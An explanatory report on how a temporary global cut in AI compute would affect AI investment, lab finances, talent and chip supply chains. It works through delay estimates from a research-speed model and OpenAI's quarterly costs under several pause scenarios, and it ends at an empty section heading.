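# Effects of a compute pause on AI investment, talent and chip supply chains

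## What a compute pause would stop and whom it would reach

A compute pause is a temporary, enforced cut in the computing power ("compute") that companies may use for artificial intelligence. Compute comes from specialised chips in large data centers. AI companies use it for training, which means making or improving a model, and for inference, which means running a finished model for users. Some people who fear that AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe have proposed a pause to gain time. They usually discuss a cut of 90 percent or more, for one to two years.

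A compute pause of one or two years could delay AI by the length of the pause, by more, or by less. The total delay is how much later a given AI capability arrives than it would have without the pause, and it depends on what happens to the money, people and factories behind AI in the meantime. If investors leave, research teams break up and chip plants turn to other products, a two-year pause might set AI back by four years. If investors, researchers and chipmakers all wait, and researchers spend the time collecting ideas to try, it might set AI back by only a few months.

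The best-known version of the idea comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum. Buterin proposed it in the January 2025 essay "d/acc: one year later", which the news site ChainCatcher republished as *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The goal, quoted in Windows Central's *Vitalik Buterin proposes a "global soft pause button"*, is to be able to cut the world's usable computing power by roughly 90 to 99 percent for one to two years when the danger is greatest, to give people more time to prepare. Buterin wanted this ability held in reserve and did not call for using it immediately.

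The button would rely on a trusted chip in every industrial-scale AI machine, which would let the machine run only if it received three signatures each week from major international bodies, at least one of them non-military. The signatures would be the same for every machine, so the signing bodies could not keep one data center running without keeping them all running. Consumer hardware would be exempt, which presumably accounts for the remaining 1 to 10 percent of compute. Windows Central also reports that Buterin expects a negligible impact on developers. That can only be true while the button stays unpressed, because pressing it would shut off a hospital's chatbot along with a laboratory's training run.

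The world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, a data note from the research group Epoch AI. At that rate, a 90 percent cut would return capacity to its level a little under two years earlier, and a 99 percent cut to its level almost four years earlier.

### Four measures that share a name

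People use "pause" and "slowdown" for at least four different measures, and the firms that would suffer under one might barely notice another.

Buterin's measure would cut all AI compute. A narrower measure would stop training but allow inference to continue. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes such a measure, a "Compute Pause Button" that would restrict access to compute to prevent anyone from training dangerously powerful systems.

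Another measure would stop the production of new chips and leave existing ones alone. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, lists a production halt as a worst-case option and judges it feasible because so few plants worldwide can make the parts. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday (2026), in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, also link how a pause would work to the severe bottlenecks in the chip supply chain. The AI researcher David Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, proposes a variant in which factories switch from chips that can train models to inference-only chips.

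The mildest measure, which its supporters call "pacing the frontier", slows the growth of AI capabilities without limiting chips. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed.

The table follows from how money moves through the industry. It shows first effects only, before investors change their expectations.

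| Measure | Revenue it touches | Jobs it touches | Factories it touches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting all AI compute | Subscriptions, sales of model access to businesses, data-center rent, new chip orders | Nearly everyone at AI labs; data-center staff and builders | Chip, memory and equipment plants, because buyers with idle chips have little reason to order more |
| Stopping training, inference continues | Rent for the chips that labs use for research; income from future models | Researchers and training engineers | Plants keep the orders that serve inference |
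| Stopping production of AI chips | Sales of chips, memory and chip-making machines; existing data centers keep earning | Chip designers, factory staff, data-center builders | AI production lines stop outright |
| Slowing capability gains | Income from new models, which arrives later | Some researchers move from capability work to safety and testing | None directly |

The second row is milder than it may look, because current AI chips can both train and run models. A cloud company could offer its idle training chips to inference customers, and those customers seem to exist. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, is growing much faster than supply. But a large block of chips would come onto the rental market all at once, and prices would probably fall. Some of the demand may also depend on a steady supply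 of better models.

The effect of a production halt starts small and grows. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that growth would otherwise have continued, a one-year halt leaves the world with about 38 percent of the compute it would have had, and a two-year halt leaves it with about 15 percent. Relative to the trend, a two-year halt is therefore close to Buterin's 90 percent cut. But no data center has to switch anything off, and chip makers bear the loss first.

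Two proposals from September 2026 brought the subject into ordinary politics. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill in the US Congress, would ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has its rules in place. It sets no cap on compute or chip output, so it is closest to the second measure. Companies that break it would face what the bill's summary calls the "corporate death penalty", and individuals up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Krueger quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari as wanting a pause at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day one" after the November midterm elections.

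The other proposal came from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued for independent evaluators inside AI companies, then an agreement among democracies to limit the pace of progress, then global coordination. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", so the essay falls under the fourth measure. The follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes setting speed limits in law and calls an outright pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

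The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with the first essay within a day, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia had already disagreed. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown that same weekend, saying America must stay ahead of China.

### Where a customer's dollar goes

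Following the money from chatbot customers to the companies that build chipmaking machines helps show whom a pause would reach. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) maps most of this chain of payments.

The dollar goes first to an AI lab, a company that trains models and sells their use. OpenAI serves around one billion people. A lab's largest costs are skilled staff and compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026 at roughly $50 billion, about triple the year before. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference and the other half for research and development, which includes training. A ban on training would therefore have ended the existing use of about half of its chips.

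Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same computing power. Its median estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, about 1 million for Meta's lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The ranges around these estimates are wide, and Google DeepMind's runs from 1 million to 2.5 million.

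OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware, so much of their money goes to renting it. Some of the rent goes to hyperscalers, very large cloud companies with other profitable businesses. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 65 percent of the global cloud market, and conventional services such as web hosting probably still bring in most of their cloud revenue. Some also goes to neoclouds such as CoreWeave, which mainly rent out AI chips and have often bought them with borrowed money. Cloud companies commonly charge by the hour for each chip, though large customers sign longer deals. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

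A data center owner's ability to pay its bills depends on utilization, the share of capacity in use. An idle chip earns no hourly rent, but payments on the loan that bought it still fall due. A neocloud has therefore committed part of its revenue to lenders before earning it. A hyperscaler can cover a shortfall in rent from its other businesses for a while.

The cloud company's own big expense is capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand for them still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that buyers together spend tens of billions of dollars a quarter on chips, not counting networking and buildings. Most of the chip spending goes to Nvidia, whose chips make up over 60 percent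 of the world's AI compute.

Google's in-house chips, TPUs, are the fast-growing alternative. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page estimates that Broadcom, which helps design them, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026. Those chips provided as much computing power as 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI's whole fleet had nine months earlier.

Nvidia and Broadcom design chips and leave the manufacturing to foundries, companies that make chips to other firms' designs. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and also dominates the packaging step that joins them to high-bandwidth memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory, which consists of stacked chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. The last cents of the dollar go to equipment makers, including the Dutch company ASML, the world's only source of the extreme-ultraviolet machines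 that print the finest circuits. A leading-edge chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars and relies on know-how that rivals struggle to copy, as Carpinelli and colleagues note.

Some firms have more than one place on the chain, and a pause would cause them losses in each. Microsoft put more than $13 billion into OpenAI between 2019 and 2023 and also rents data centers to it. SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google while running a lab that competes with both.

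All of these links are built for fast growth. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, down from roughly sixfold a year in 2023. Capacity to run AI agents grew faster still, 4.6-fold in a year by Li's estimate. About 10 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, so even a pause that bound only the United States would reach most of the world's AI chips.

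### Collapse or waiting

There are two rival hypotheses about what a pause would do to this chain. Under the collapse hypothesis, financing runs out, teams break up, and factories are cancelled, closed or converted. Much of this is lasting loss, meaning damage that remains after the pause ends. Under the waiting hypothesis, lenders extend their loans, labs keep their staff, chip makers maintain their production lines, and everything resumes at once when the pause ends. Progress might even be faster than before for a time because of compute overhang, the computing power that companies built up during the pause but could not use.

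The total delay would be longer than the pause if the collapse hypothesis is right, and about as long or shorter if the waiting hypothesis is right. No one can observe the total delay directly, because that would require knowing when the capability would have arrived without a pause. The restart lag, which is the time after a pause ends before compute growth, staffing or lending returns to its earlier pace, is easier to measure. It would be strong evidence for collapse if, two years after a pause, AI chip sales were still below their old level, neoclouds could not borrow, and most of the researchers who had left were working elsewhere. Waiting would look right if sales were doubling every nine months again within two or three quarters, with the same people in the same labs.

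The truth could also be a mixture, though not necessarily an even one. New chips are little use without a lender to finance them or a cloud company to buy them, and a full data center can't produce a better model without people who know how to train one. Losing any one of these could therefore hold up the rest. The length of the delay would depend on how quickly someone could replace what was lost, and a neocloud is much easier to replace than a foundry.

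No government has ever imposed a compute pause, so all the evidence is indirect. Some of it comes from models, whose results depend heavily on their inputs. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines when to pause during a period in which AI speeds up its own research. A pause with continued safety work starts in month 1.5 if compute grows 8-fold over that period, and in month 17.8 if it grows 64-fold. The paper's reference case also assumes that compute does not grow during the 12-month pause. That simplification is reasonable for the paper's purpose, but the model cannot be used to judge whether the chip industry would survive the year intact.

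Market reactions, such as the trading that followed Amodei's essay, reflect investors' guesses on a given day about whether a measure will pass as well as what it would do. Company accounts are firmer evidence because they record a firm's debts, cash and purchase commitments. From these one can work out how long the firm could last without income, but not whether its owners would choose to keep it going.

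The closest precedent in subject came in June 2026, when the US government pulled Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, by Parekh's count, and then restricted OpenAI's. Martindale (2026) describes the alarm among European and Canadian leaders in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. The episode shows that a government can suddenly cut off a leading AI product. But it limited the sale of particular models, not the use of chips, and three weeks is too short for a lender to go bankrupt or a laboratory to lose its staff.

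Other industries have had longer stoppages and slumps. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, describes the American telecommunications boom, in which listed companies' capital expenditure rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000 and fell to $49 billion by 2002. The failures of WorldCom and Global Crossing look like collapse, but the fibre-optic cable stayed in the ground and later carried the internet's growth, which looks more like a delay.

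Marciniak qualifies the comparison with AI. AI chips lose value much faster than cable, so hardware left unused through a two-year pause would be worth much less by the end. But much of today's spending comes from profitable companies with large cash flows, while the telecom boom relied on heavily indebted newcomers. The telecom slump also began because investors had overestimated demand, whereas a compute pause would begin by order, possibly while customers were still waiting for chips, and investors would know that the order was meant to be temporary.

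## How a pause can cost less or more time than it lasts

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* considers what could happen after labs stop improving their models for a year. The labs could resume progress at the old rate, so that every later advance arrives a year late, or they could catch up with the curve they would have followed without a pause. The post places the truth "somewhere in the middle". Neither possibility covers the collapse hypothesis, under which labs progress more slowly after the pause than they did before it.

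An equation in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan, can cover all of these outcomes if we specify what happens to the supply of compute. Gan wrote it to study catastrophic risk, and its inputs are rough, but it is still useful for identifying which kinds of damage would cause long delays and which would cause short ones.

### The research law

Gan models one stretch of AI development. The stretch begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Within it, capability advances at this speed:

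Speed of progress = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

F is the capability of the lab's best model, scaled from 0 at the start of the stretch to 1 at the end. K is the lab's total compute, and x is the share used for research on stronger models. In Gan's scenario, x is one half at full speed, and the other half of the compute goes to customers and safety research.

Research productivity, φ (phi), is how much progress a given amount of research compute yields. It depends on F because AI models help with AI research. In the scenario, the same compute produces progress ten times as fast at the end of the stretch as at the beginning.

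The exponent ε (epsilon) measures how strongly research speed responds to compute. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, sets it at one half, which means taking a square root, so a lab needs four times the compute to do research twice as fast. The whole term (xK)^ε is research capacity, and Gan describes the law as "research productivity times research capacity".

In the scenario, compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year. Research capacity is the square root of compute, so it doubles in a year. At full speed, the stretch takes 18 months.

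The assumption that matters most here is that K keeps growing during a pause. Capability research stops, so x falls to zero, but new chips go on arriving at the data centers. A lab that resumes after 12 months has four times the compute it had when it stopped and can do research twice as fast. (The flat-compute pause mentioned earlier serves only to estimate how productive safety research is.)

### How a lab catches up

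Here, a base month is the research a lab can do in one month at the capacity it has at the start of the period. If capacity doubles every year, a lab working at full speed for 18 months does about 31.7 base months of research, with 17.3 in the first year and 14.3 in the last six months.

A pause leaves this total unchanged, because the lab still has to pass through the same capability levels, and at each level its models help its researchers as much as they would have without the pause. With the 18 months taken as given, the delay therefore does not depend on how much AI speeds up AI research.

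For a pause that begins in month *z* and lasts *d* months, Gan's catch-up formula becomes, with capacity doubling every 12 months:

2^(p/12) = 2^(t/12) + 2^(z/12) × (2^(d/12) − 1)

Here *t* is the month in which a capability would have arrived if research had continued at full speed, and *p* is the month in which it arrives with the pause. The last term measures the research the lab missed by stopping and has to make up afterward.

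For a 12-month pause at the start, *z* is 0 and *d* is 12, so the last term equals 1. Without the pause, the stretch would have ended in month 18, and 2^(18/12) is 2.83. The sum is 3.83, which corresponds to month 23.2. The stretch ends only 5.2 months late because, after the pause, the lab does in 11.2 months what would otherwise have taken 18.

That figure applies only to the end of the stretch. A capability the lab was about to reach when the pause began comes the full 12 months late, one due in month 6 comes 9.3 months late, and one due in month 12 comes 7.0 months late. Catching up takes time, so the pause most delays the capabilities that were closest. A later pause delays the end of the stretch more because it leaves less time to catch up. If the pause begins in month 12, the end slips by 9.3 months.

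A lab also doesn't have to use its added compute to catch up after a pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes a policy in which the lab resumes with one eighth of its compute on capability research instead of one half. Because its compute has quadrupled by then, this is the same amount of research compute as before the pause, and every milestone arrives exactly a year late. The lab can use the rest for safety research or for customers. A government that wanted to keep the full year of delay could order this limit, if it could still enforce limits on research after the pause.

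### Four restarts

The 5.2 months rest on compute growing as if nothing had happened. The same law gives the delay under less favorable conditions.

In the second case, compute stops growing during the pause and starts growing again the day it ends. The lab resumes with the same compute it had when the pause began, takes the usual 18 months, and finishes 12 months late.

In the third case, compute also stays flat for a year after the pause. During that year the lab does 12 base months of research with its old machines, which leaves about 19.7 base months to do. Growth then resumes, and the remaining research takes 13.1 months. The pause, the flat year and this last stage take 37.1 months in total, which is 19.1 months longer than at full speed.

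In the fourth case, growth resumes immediately but a quarter of the compute is gone. Research capacity falls to about 0.87 of its previous level, the square root of 0.75. The remaining work takes 19.65 months instead of 18, so the total delay is about 13.7 months.

| What happens to compute | Delay after a 12-month pause | Delay after a 24-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps growing throughout | 5.2 months | 12.5 months |
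| It stops growing during the pause, then resumes at once | 12 months | 24 months |
| It stops growing during the pause and for a year afterward | 19.1 months | 31.1 months |
| It stops growing during the pause, a quarter is lost, then growth resumes at once | 13.7 months | 25.7 months |

Only the 5.2-month figure appears in Gan's paper as a delay. The other seven figures and all the variations below are calculated from the paper's law with the stated changes.

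After a 24-month pause with uninterrupted growth, the lab has 16 times its old compute and four times its old research capacity, so it needs only 6.5 months to finish. Still, doubling the pause from 12 months to 24 more than doubles the delay, from 5.2 months to 12.5. This is because there were only 18 months of work to speed up, and the first year of waiting already provides much of the possible time saving. In the other three cases, a second year adds 12 months to the delay because the lab restarts from the same point as after one year.

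The total delay equals the length of the pause plus the delays from restart lag and lasting loss, minus catch-up. In the first case, it is 12 months minus 6.8 months of catch-up, or 5.2 months. The third case adds 7.1 months from restart lag, and the fourth adds 1.7 months from lasting loss.

Each part counts months of delay, which can differ from calendar months. The restart lag in the third case lasts 12 months but adds only 7.1 months of delay, because researchers are back at work throughout, though without new machines. The parts also affect one another, so a lab that loses a quarter of its compute and then has a flat year finishes about 21.3 months late, half a month more than the sum of the delays each loss would cause alone.

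### A missing year against missing machines

In this model, a year without growth in the number of AI chips causes about four times as much delay as permanently losing a quarter of the world's AI chips. Many people would probably guess the opposite, because the permanent loss sounds more drastic.

This is because compute grows so fast. If a lab's compute grows fourfold per year, the lab can replace the loss of a quarter of it in 2.5 months. But after a year without growth, the lab has only a quarter of the compute it would otherwise have had. Losing machines would cause the same delay only if the lab lost about 69 percent of them.

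The comparison also holds if research speed rises in direct proportion to compute (an exponent of one) rather than to its square root. If the stretch still took 18 months, a flat year would bring the total delay to 22.4 months and a lost quarter would bring it to 14.2 months.

The same method gives the delay from a halt to chip production. If no new chips arrive for a year but research continues on the existing ones, the stretch ends 7.1 months late. That is longer than the 5.2-month delay from a year-long research pause during which chips keep arriving.

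A data center's bankruptcy therefore has little effect on the length of the delay if another company buys and runs its chips, but a year without new chip orders has a large effect, whether lenders or chip factories are the cause. Both can happen together, since a wave of bankruptcies might destroy little hardware and still frighten investors away from the next round of building.

### Whether compute would keep growing

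In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan assumes that compute "grows exogenously, whatever the rule", meaning that it follows a fixed path set outside the model. Gan concedes in the companion paper that pacing can change the incentive to invest. The assumption of fixed growth is the weakest point in the 5.2-month figure, because someone has to pay for a fourfold increase in compute during a year when nobody may use it to build a better model.

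Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a reason to doubt that investors would keep expanding compute at the same rate through a year-long pause. They are unlikely to commit to a thousandfold expansion at once, and prefer to expand perhaps tenfold at a time and check the returns before paying for the next step. A pause on new models would remove much of the evidence they use to judge those returns. Some projects already under way would still be finished, so growth would probably fade over the year instead of stopping on the first day.

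If compute grew at half its usual rate during a 12-month pause and at the full rate afterward, the delay would be about 8.4 months. This seems a more reasonable central guess than 5.2 or 12 months for a pause that investors expect to end on time. If they doubted that it would end, the third case would be a better guess.

Investment could also rise. Gan points out that a lab limited to using a small share of its compute for research might buy more compute to restore its speed. Labs could also buy more as a pause with a known end date nears its end, since each would want to be ready on the first day after it.

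The first case is most plausible under a ban on training alone, because inference customers would still pay for new chips. It is unlikely under a 90 percent cut in all AI compute and impossible under a ban on chip production.

History provides a little evidence. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, looked for technologies that leapt ahead after a stoppage and found that such leaps are uncommon. Land speed records were a partial example, but the catch-up did not last. Something similar may have happened to the United States Navy between the world wars, though not to the navies of the other great powers. The post is meant to model cases in which very little effort goes into a technology while its development is stopped. This evidence favors the second case over the first. But AI chips, unlike a car built to break the land speed record, can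 earn money doing something other than the banned activity.

Continued growth in compute during a pause also shortens the time that someone who does not observe it would need to catch up. Gan considers a leading country that has stopped and a rival six months behind. If the rival started at once, it would need 12 months to catch up, partly because it learns from the leader's published and leaked methods, which help less as the gap closes. If it started secretly a year into a joint pause, it would have more compute and would need 8.6 months. After two years, it would need 5.7 months. For the world as a whole, the delay ends when the first developer passes the frozen frontier, and growing compute makes that happen sooner.

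### Ideas found during the pause

The law also leaves out algorithmic improvements during a pause. Under it, research productivity depends only on the capability of the lab's best model, so while that model stays the same, the lab learns nothing about how to build the next one. That is hard to believe, because several thousand researchers would have a year to work on the problem.

Lifland and colleagues expect people to keep finding ways to run models more efficiently even if all compute has to serve customers. They also worry that companies would generate training data to use after the pause. Both would make the restart faster than Gan's law implies.

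Better algorithms could have a large effect. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats them as equivalent to more hardware, because a lab then needs less compute for the same result. It cites one estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), published estimates range from threefold to 60-fold a year.

This example uses the low end and the second case, in which the amount of hardware stays fixed. If algorithms improved threefold during a 12-month pause, the lab would restart as though it had three times the compute. Its research capacity would be 1.73 times the old level, and the delay would fall from 12 months to about 6.5. If algorithms progressed at half that pace (a factor of 1.73 over the year), the delay would be about 9.1 months. Both estimates probably overstate the time saved, because the lab would have found some of the same ideas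 anyway during its 18 months of normal work.

A competing model suggests that a pause would delay AI progress by almost as long as it lasts. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that algorithmic progress comes from experiments and that compute limits the number of experiments, so algorithms stop improving without compute for experiments. They measure capability by time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that an AI completes in half of its attempts. In their model, halving the growth of research compute also halves the growth of the time horizon.

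They tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family were trained with nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. If they are right, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a rising straight line with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained about 91 percent of the variation, and about 95 percent after a correction for how efficiently the developers had used their compute. They do not call this decisive, because it comes from only two families and the line bends a little at the top.

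The test supports the link between compute and capability at a given level of algorithms. It provides much less evidence on whether new algorithms need compute, which is the question that matters for a pause. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the equation, so that progress depends on both compute and labor. In that version, progress no longer stops when compute stops growing, as long as the research workforce keeps growing.

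Separate evidence suggests that much apparent algorithmic progress is an effect of scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) looked at language models from 2017 to 2023 and attributed 88 percent of its estimated efficiency gains (on a logarithmic scale) to the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more when a lab has more compute. If so, the yearly rates above partly reflect growing compute budgets and would fall if those budgets stopped growing.

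*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) works through an extreme version of this, in which better algorithms raise capability only when there is enough training compute to use them. Capability then stagnates once compute stops growing. Ideas from the pause would still raise capability later, as new machines arrived. Under this view, the time saving comes early in the first case, where the machines are already available, and late in the second.

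The paper adds that a long limit on compute might lead researchers to seek algorithms that get more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent, which could also shorten the delay. *The Closing Window* warns that as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, someone could eventually train one on a small cluster that no inspector monitors. The capability would then arrive during the pause, and the restart would hardly matter.

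All of this shortens the delay, but by an uncertain amount. If experiments are banned along with training, the delay could plausibly be a few months shorter than 12. If researchers may keep running small experiments, it could be only six months.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

The 18-month figure comes from Lifland and colleagues, who gave it "for the sake of example" and said they were highly uncertain about it. It describes a period that begins only when AI has fully automated software engineering. Their median estimates for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030, so a pause ordered today might fall before the period the model covers.

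The delay in the first case depends heavily on the length of the stretch. With a nine-month stretch, a 12-month pause at the start would delay the end by 8.1 months. With a 36-month stretch, Gan's slow scenario, the delay would be only 2.0 months, because the lab has longer to use its extra compute. In the third case, the delay instead grows from 19.1 months to 22.4. Continued compute growth therefore matters more when the path to advanced AI is slower. Gan cites AI Futures Project forecasts with medians of 9 to 18 months for this stretch, and a one-in-ten chance that it lasts more than 3.6 years in some versions and more than 15.5 years in others.

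Gan's growth rate of fourfold a year is between two measured rates. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Chip sales have grown 2.5-fold a year, as noted earlier. If a lab's compute grew at that slower rate and the stretch still took 18 months, the four delays after a 12-month pause would be about 6.7, 12, 17.2 and 13.9 months. The extra delay from a flat year would be smaller than with fourfold growth, but still more than twice the extra delay from losing a quarter of the machines.

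Gan's pause stops capability research completely, but a 90 percent cut in compute would not. If labs could spend the remaining tenth as they liked and kept their usual research share, the square root would leave them with about 32 percent of their research capacity. A year at that capacity, with no growth in compute until the cut ended, would delay the end of the stretch by 10.6 months instead of 12. A 99 percent cut would delay it by 11.6 months. The square root probably doesn't hold for cuts this deep, since a training run that needs a hundred thousand chips can't be done at a third of the speed on ten thousand. But labs could still run many smaller experiments and use what they learned when the other chips came back on.

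## Revenue, spending and share prices of AI companies

The delay estimates above assume that AI labs will still be in business when the pause ends. That assumption may not hold, because the largest labs already spend far more than they earn. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI therefore spent about $20.9 billion that quarter, just over twice its revenue.

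### One quarter at OpenAI

The effect of a pause on that loss depends on where the $20.9 billion goes. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, which is $12.5 billion a quarter if spread evenly. If OpenAI still divides its compute as it did in 2025, half of this ($6.25 billion) pays for inference and half for research and training. On this rough breakdown, the remaining $8.4 billion pays for everything else, such as staff, marketing and any share of sales that OpenAI owes to partners.

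All three figures are rough. The compute bill probably grew during the year, so the third quarter's share may be above $12.5 billion, which would make "everything else" smaller. Companies also usually exclude share-based pay from an adjusted loss, so staff probably cost more than these figures show.

The table shows this quarter's figures, in billions of dollars, under different kinds of pause. Every row after the first is calculated from the assumptions above.

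| Case | Revenue | Compute | Other costs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The quarter as reported | 10.0 | 12.5 | 8.4 | 10.9 |
| Training stops; OpenAI keeps paying for idle research chips | 10.0 | 12.5 | 8.4 | 10.9 |
| Training stops; OpenAI hands the research chips back | 10.0 | 6.3 | 8.4 | 4.7 |
| Training stops; OpenAI serves twice as much at three-quarters of the old price | 15.0 | 12.5 | 8.4 | 5.9 |
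| Compute falls 90 percent; rent is still due; prices stay the same | 2.0 | 12.5 | 8.4 | 18.9 |
| Compute falls 90 percent; rent stops on idle chips; prices stay the same | 2.0 | 1.3 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Compute falls 90 percent; rent is still due; prices rise fivefold | 10.0 | 12.5 | 8.4 | 10.9 |

### If only training stops

A lab can keep selling its existing products during a ban on training, so its revenue need not fall at first. Its losses need not shrink either, because stopping research saves money only if the lab can return its chips, rent them to someone else or find another use for them. OpenAI, for example, probably has to pay for the chips it rents on long-term contracts whether or not it uses them.

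AI companies could also use their research chips to serve customers. In this breakdown, OpenAI earns about $1.60 for each dollar it spends on inference compute. If it could earn the same rate on all its research chips, its revenue would double to $20 billion and its loss would nearly disappear. But every other lab would do the same at the same time, so prices would fall. OpenAI's revenue would still rise as long as prices fell by less than half. Extra use by subscribers wouldn't add revenue, though, because they pay a flat monthly fee.

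OpenAI's commitments to buy future compute are a bigger danger than its current compute bill. They add nothing to this quarter's loss because payments begin when the data centers open, but some would open during the pause. If OpenAI's compute commitment doubled in 2027, after roughly tripling in 2026, and sales and other costs stayed the same, its quarterly loss would reach $23.4 billion, and half of its chips would be research chips that it could not use for research. A lab in that position would have a strong reason to renegotiate its commitments as soon as a pause looked likely.

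Over a longer period, the effect on sales depends on which labs have to stop training. If all of them stop, customers have no better model to switch to, and a two-year-old model might keep selling reasonably well. If the pause applies only to the leading labs, weaker competitors can catch up and take their customers.

### If all compute falls by 90 percent

A lab with a tenth of its chips running would probably stop research and use all its remaining compute to serve paying customers. It would be serving them with a fifth of the compute it previously used for inference, so at the old prices, OpenAI's revenue would fall from $10 billion to $2 billion.

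The size of the loss then depends almost entirely on whether OpenAI has to keep paying rent on idle chips. If it does, it loses $18.9 billion a quarter, or about $76 billion over a year-long pause. If it doesn't, it loses $7.7 billion a quarter, which is less than it loses now. The cloud companies would then go without $11.25 billion of OpenAI's rent every quarter, which some of them need to repay loans.

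Cutting staff would help much less than getting out of leases. Even if OpenAI eliminated all $8.4 billion of its other costs, it would still lose $10.5 billion a quarter if it had to keep paying rent. A lab that expects to restart therefore has a very strong financial reason to get out of its leases but a fairly weak one to dismiss its researchers.

These figures assume a lab that keeps a tenth of its computing power. Buterin's all-or-nothing switch would be harsher, because a lab's data centers would earn nothing while they were shut off. The signing bodies could approximate a 90 percent cut by approving operation for one week in ten, but few customers would pay much for a service that is unavailable for nine weeks at a time.

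### Whether scarcity would raise prices

Prices would surely rise if nine tenths of the supply disappeared. Whether they would rise enough to make up for the lost sales depends on price elasticity, which measures how much customers cut back when the price rises. At an elasticity of 1, a 1 percent price increase reduces purchases by about 1 percent and leaves revenue unchanged.

If elasticity is a constant *e*, and the lab can sell a share *q* of its old volume, then revenue changes by a factor of q^(1 − 1/e). With *q* at one fifth, the results vary enormously:

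| Elasticity | Price compared with before | Quarterly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 times | $50 billion |
| 1 | 5 times | $10 billion |
| 2 | 2.2 times | $4.5 billion |

The $50 billion figure is hard to believe, since few customers could afford a 25-fold increase. But elasticity is probably low in the first weeks, when companies that have built AI into their daily work have no alternative ready. It would rise as they rehired people, switched to ordinary software or learned to do with less. Prices would therefore probably spike and then fall partway back.

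A lab could also protect its revenue by serving paying customers first. If free users now take half of OpenAI's inference compute (an assumption for illustration), paying customers use about $3.1 billion of it a quarter. The $1.25 billion of compute left after the cut would cover 40 percent of their use. Revenue at old prices would be $4 billion, and prices would need to rise 2.5-fold, rather than fivefold, to bring revenue back to its earlier level. Moving customers to smaller models would let the remaining chips meet more of their demand.

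Several things would hold prices down. Buterin's design would exempt consumer hardware, so people could run freely available models at home. Business customers with fixed-price contracts would insist on the agreed price. Governments might also be unwilling to let hospitals bid against law firms for the chips still working, especially because a government order had caused the shortage.

If a lab rents chips by the hour, the cloud company can raise the rent and take most of the gain from higher prices. A lab with a long lease on chips that are still running can keep paying the old price for compute and sell at the new one.

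### Would a slowdown help the labs financially?

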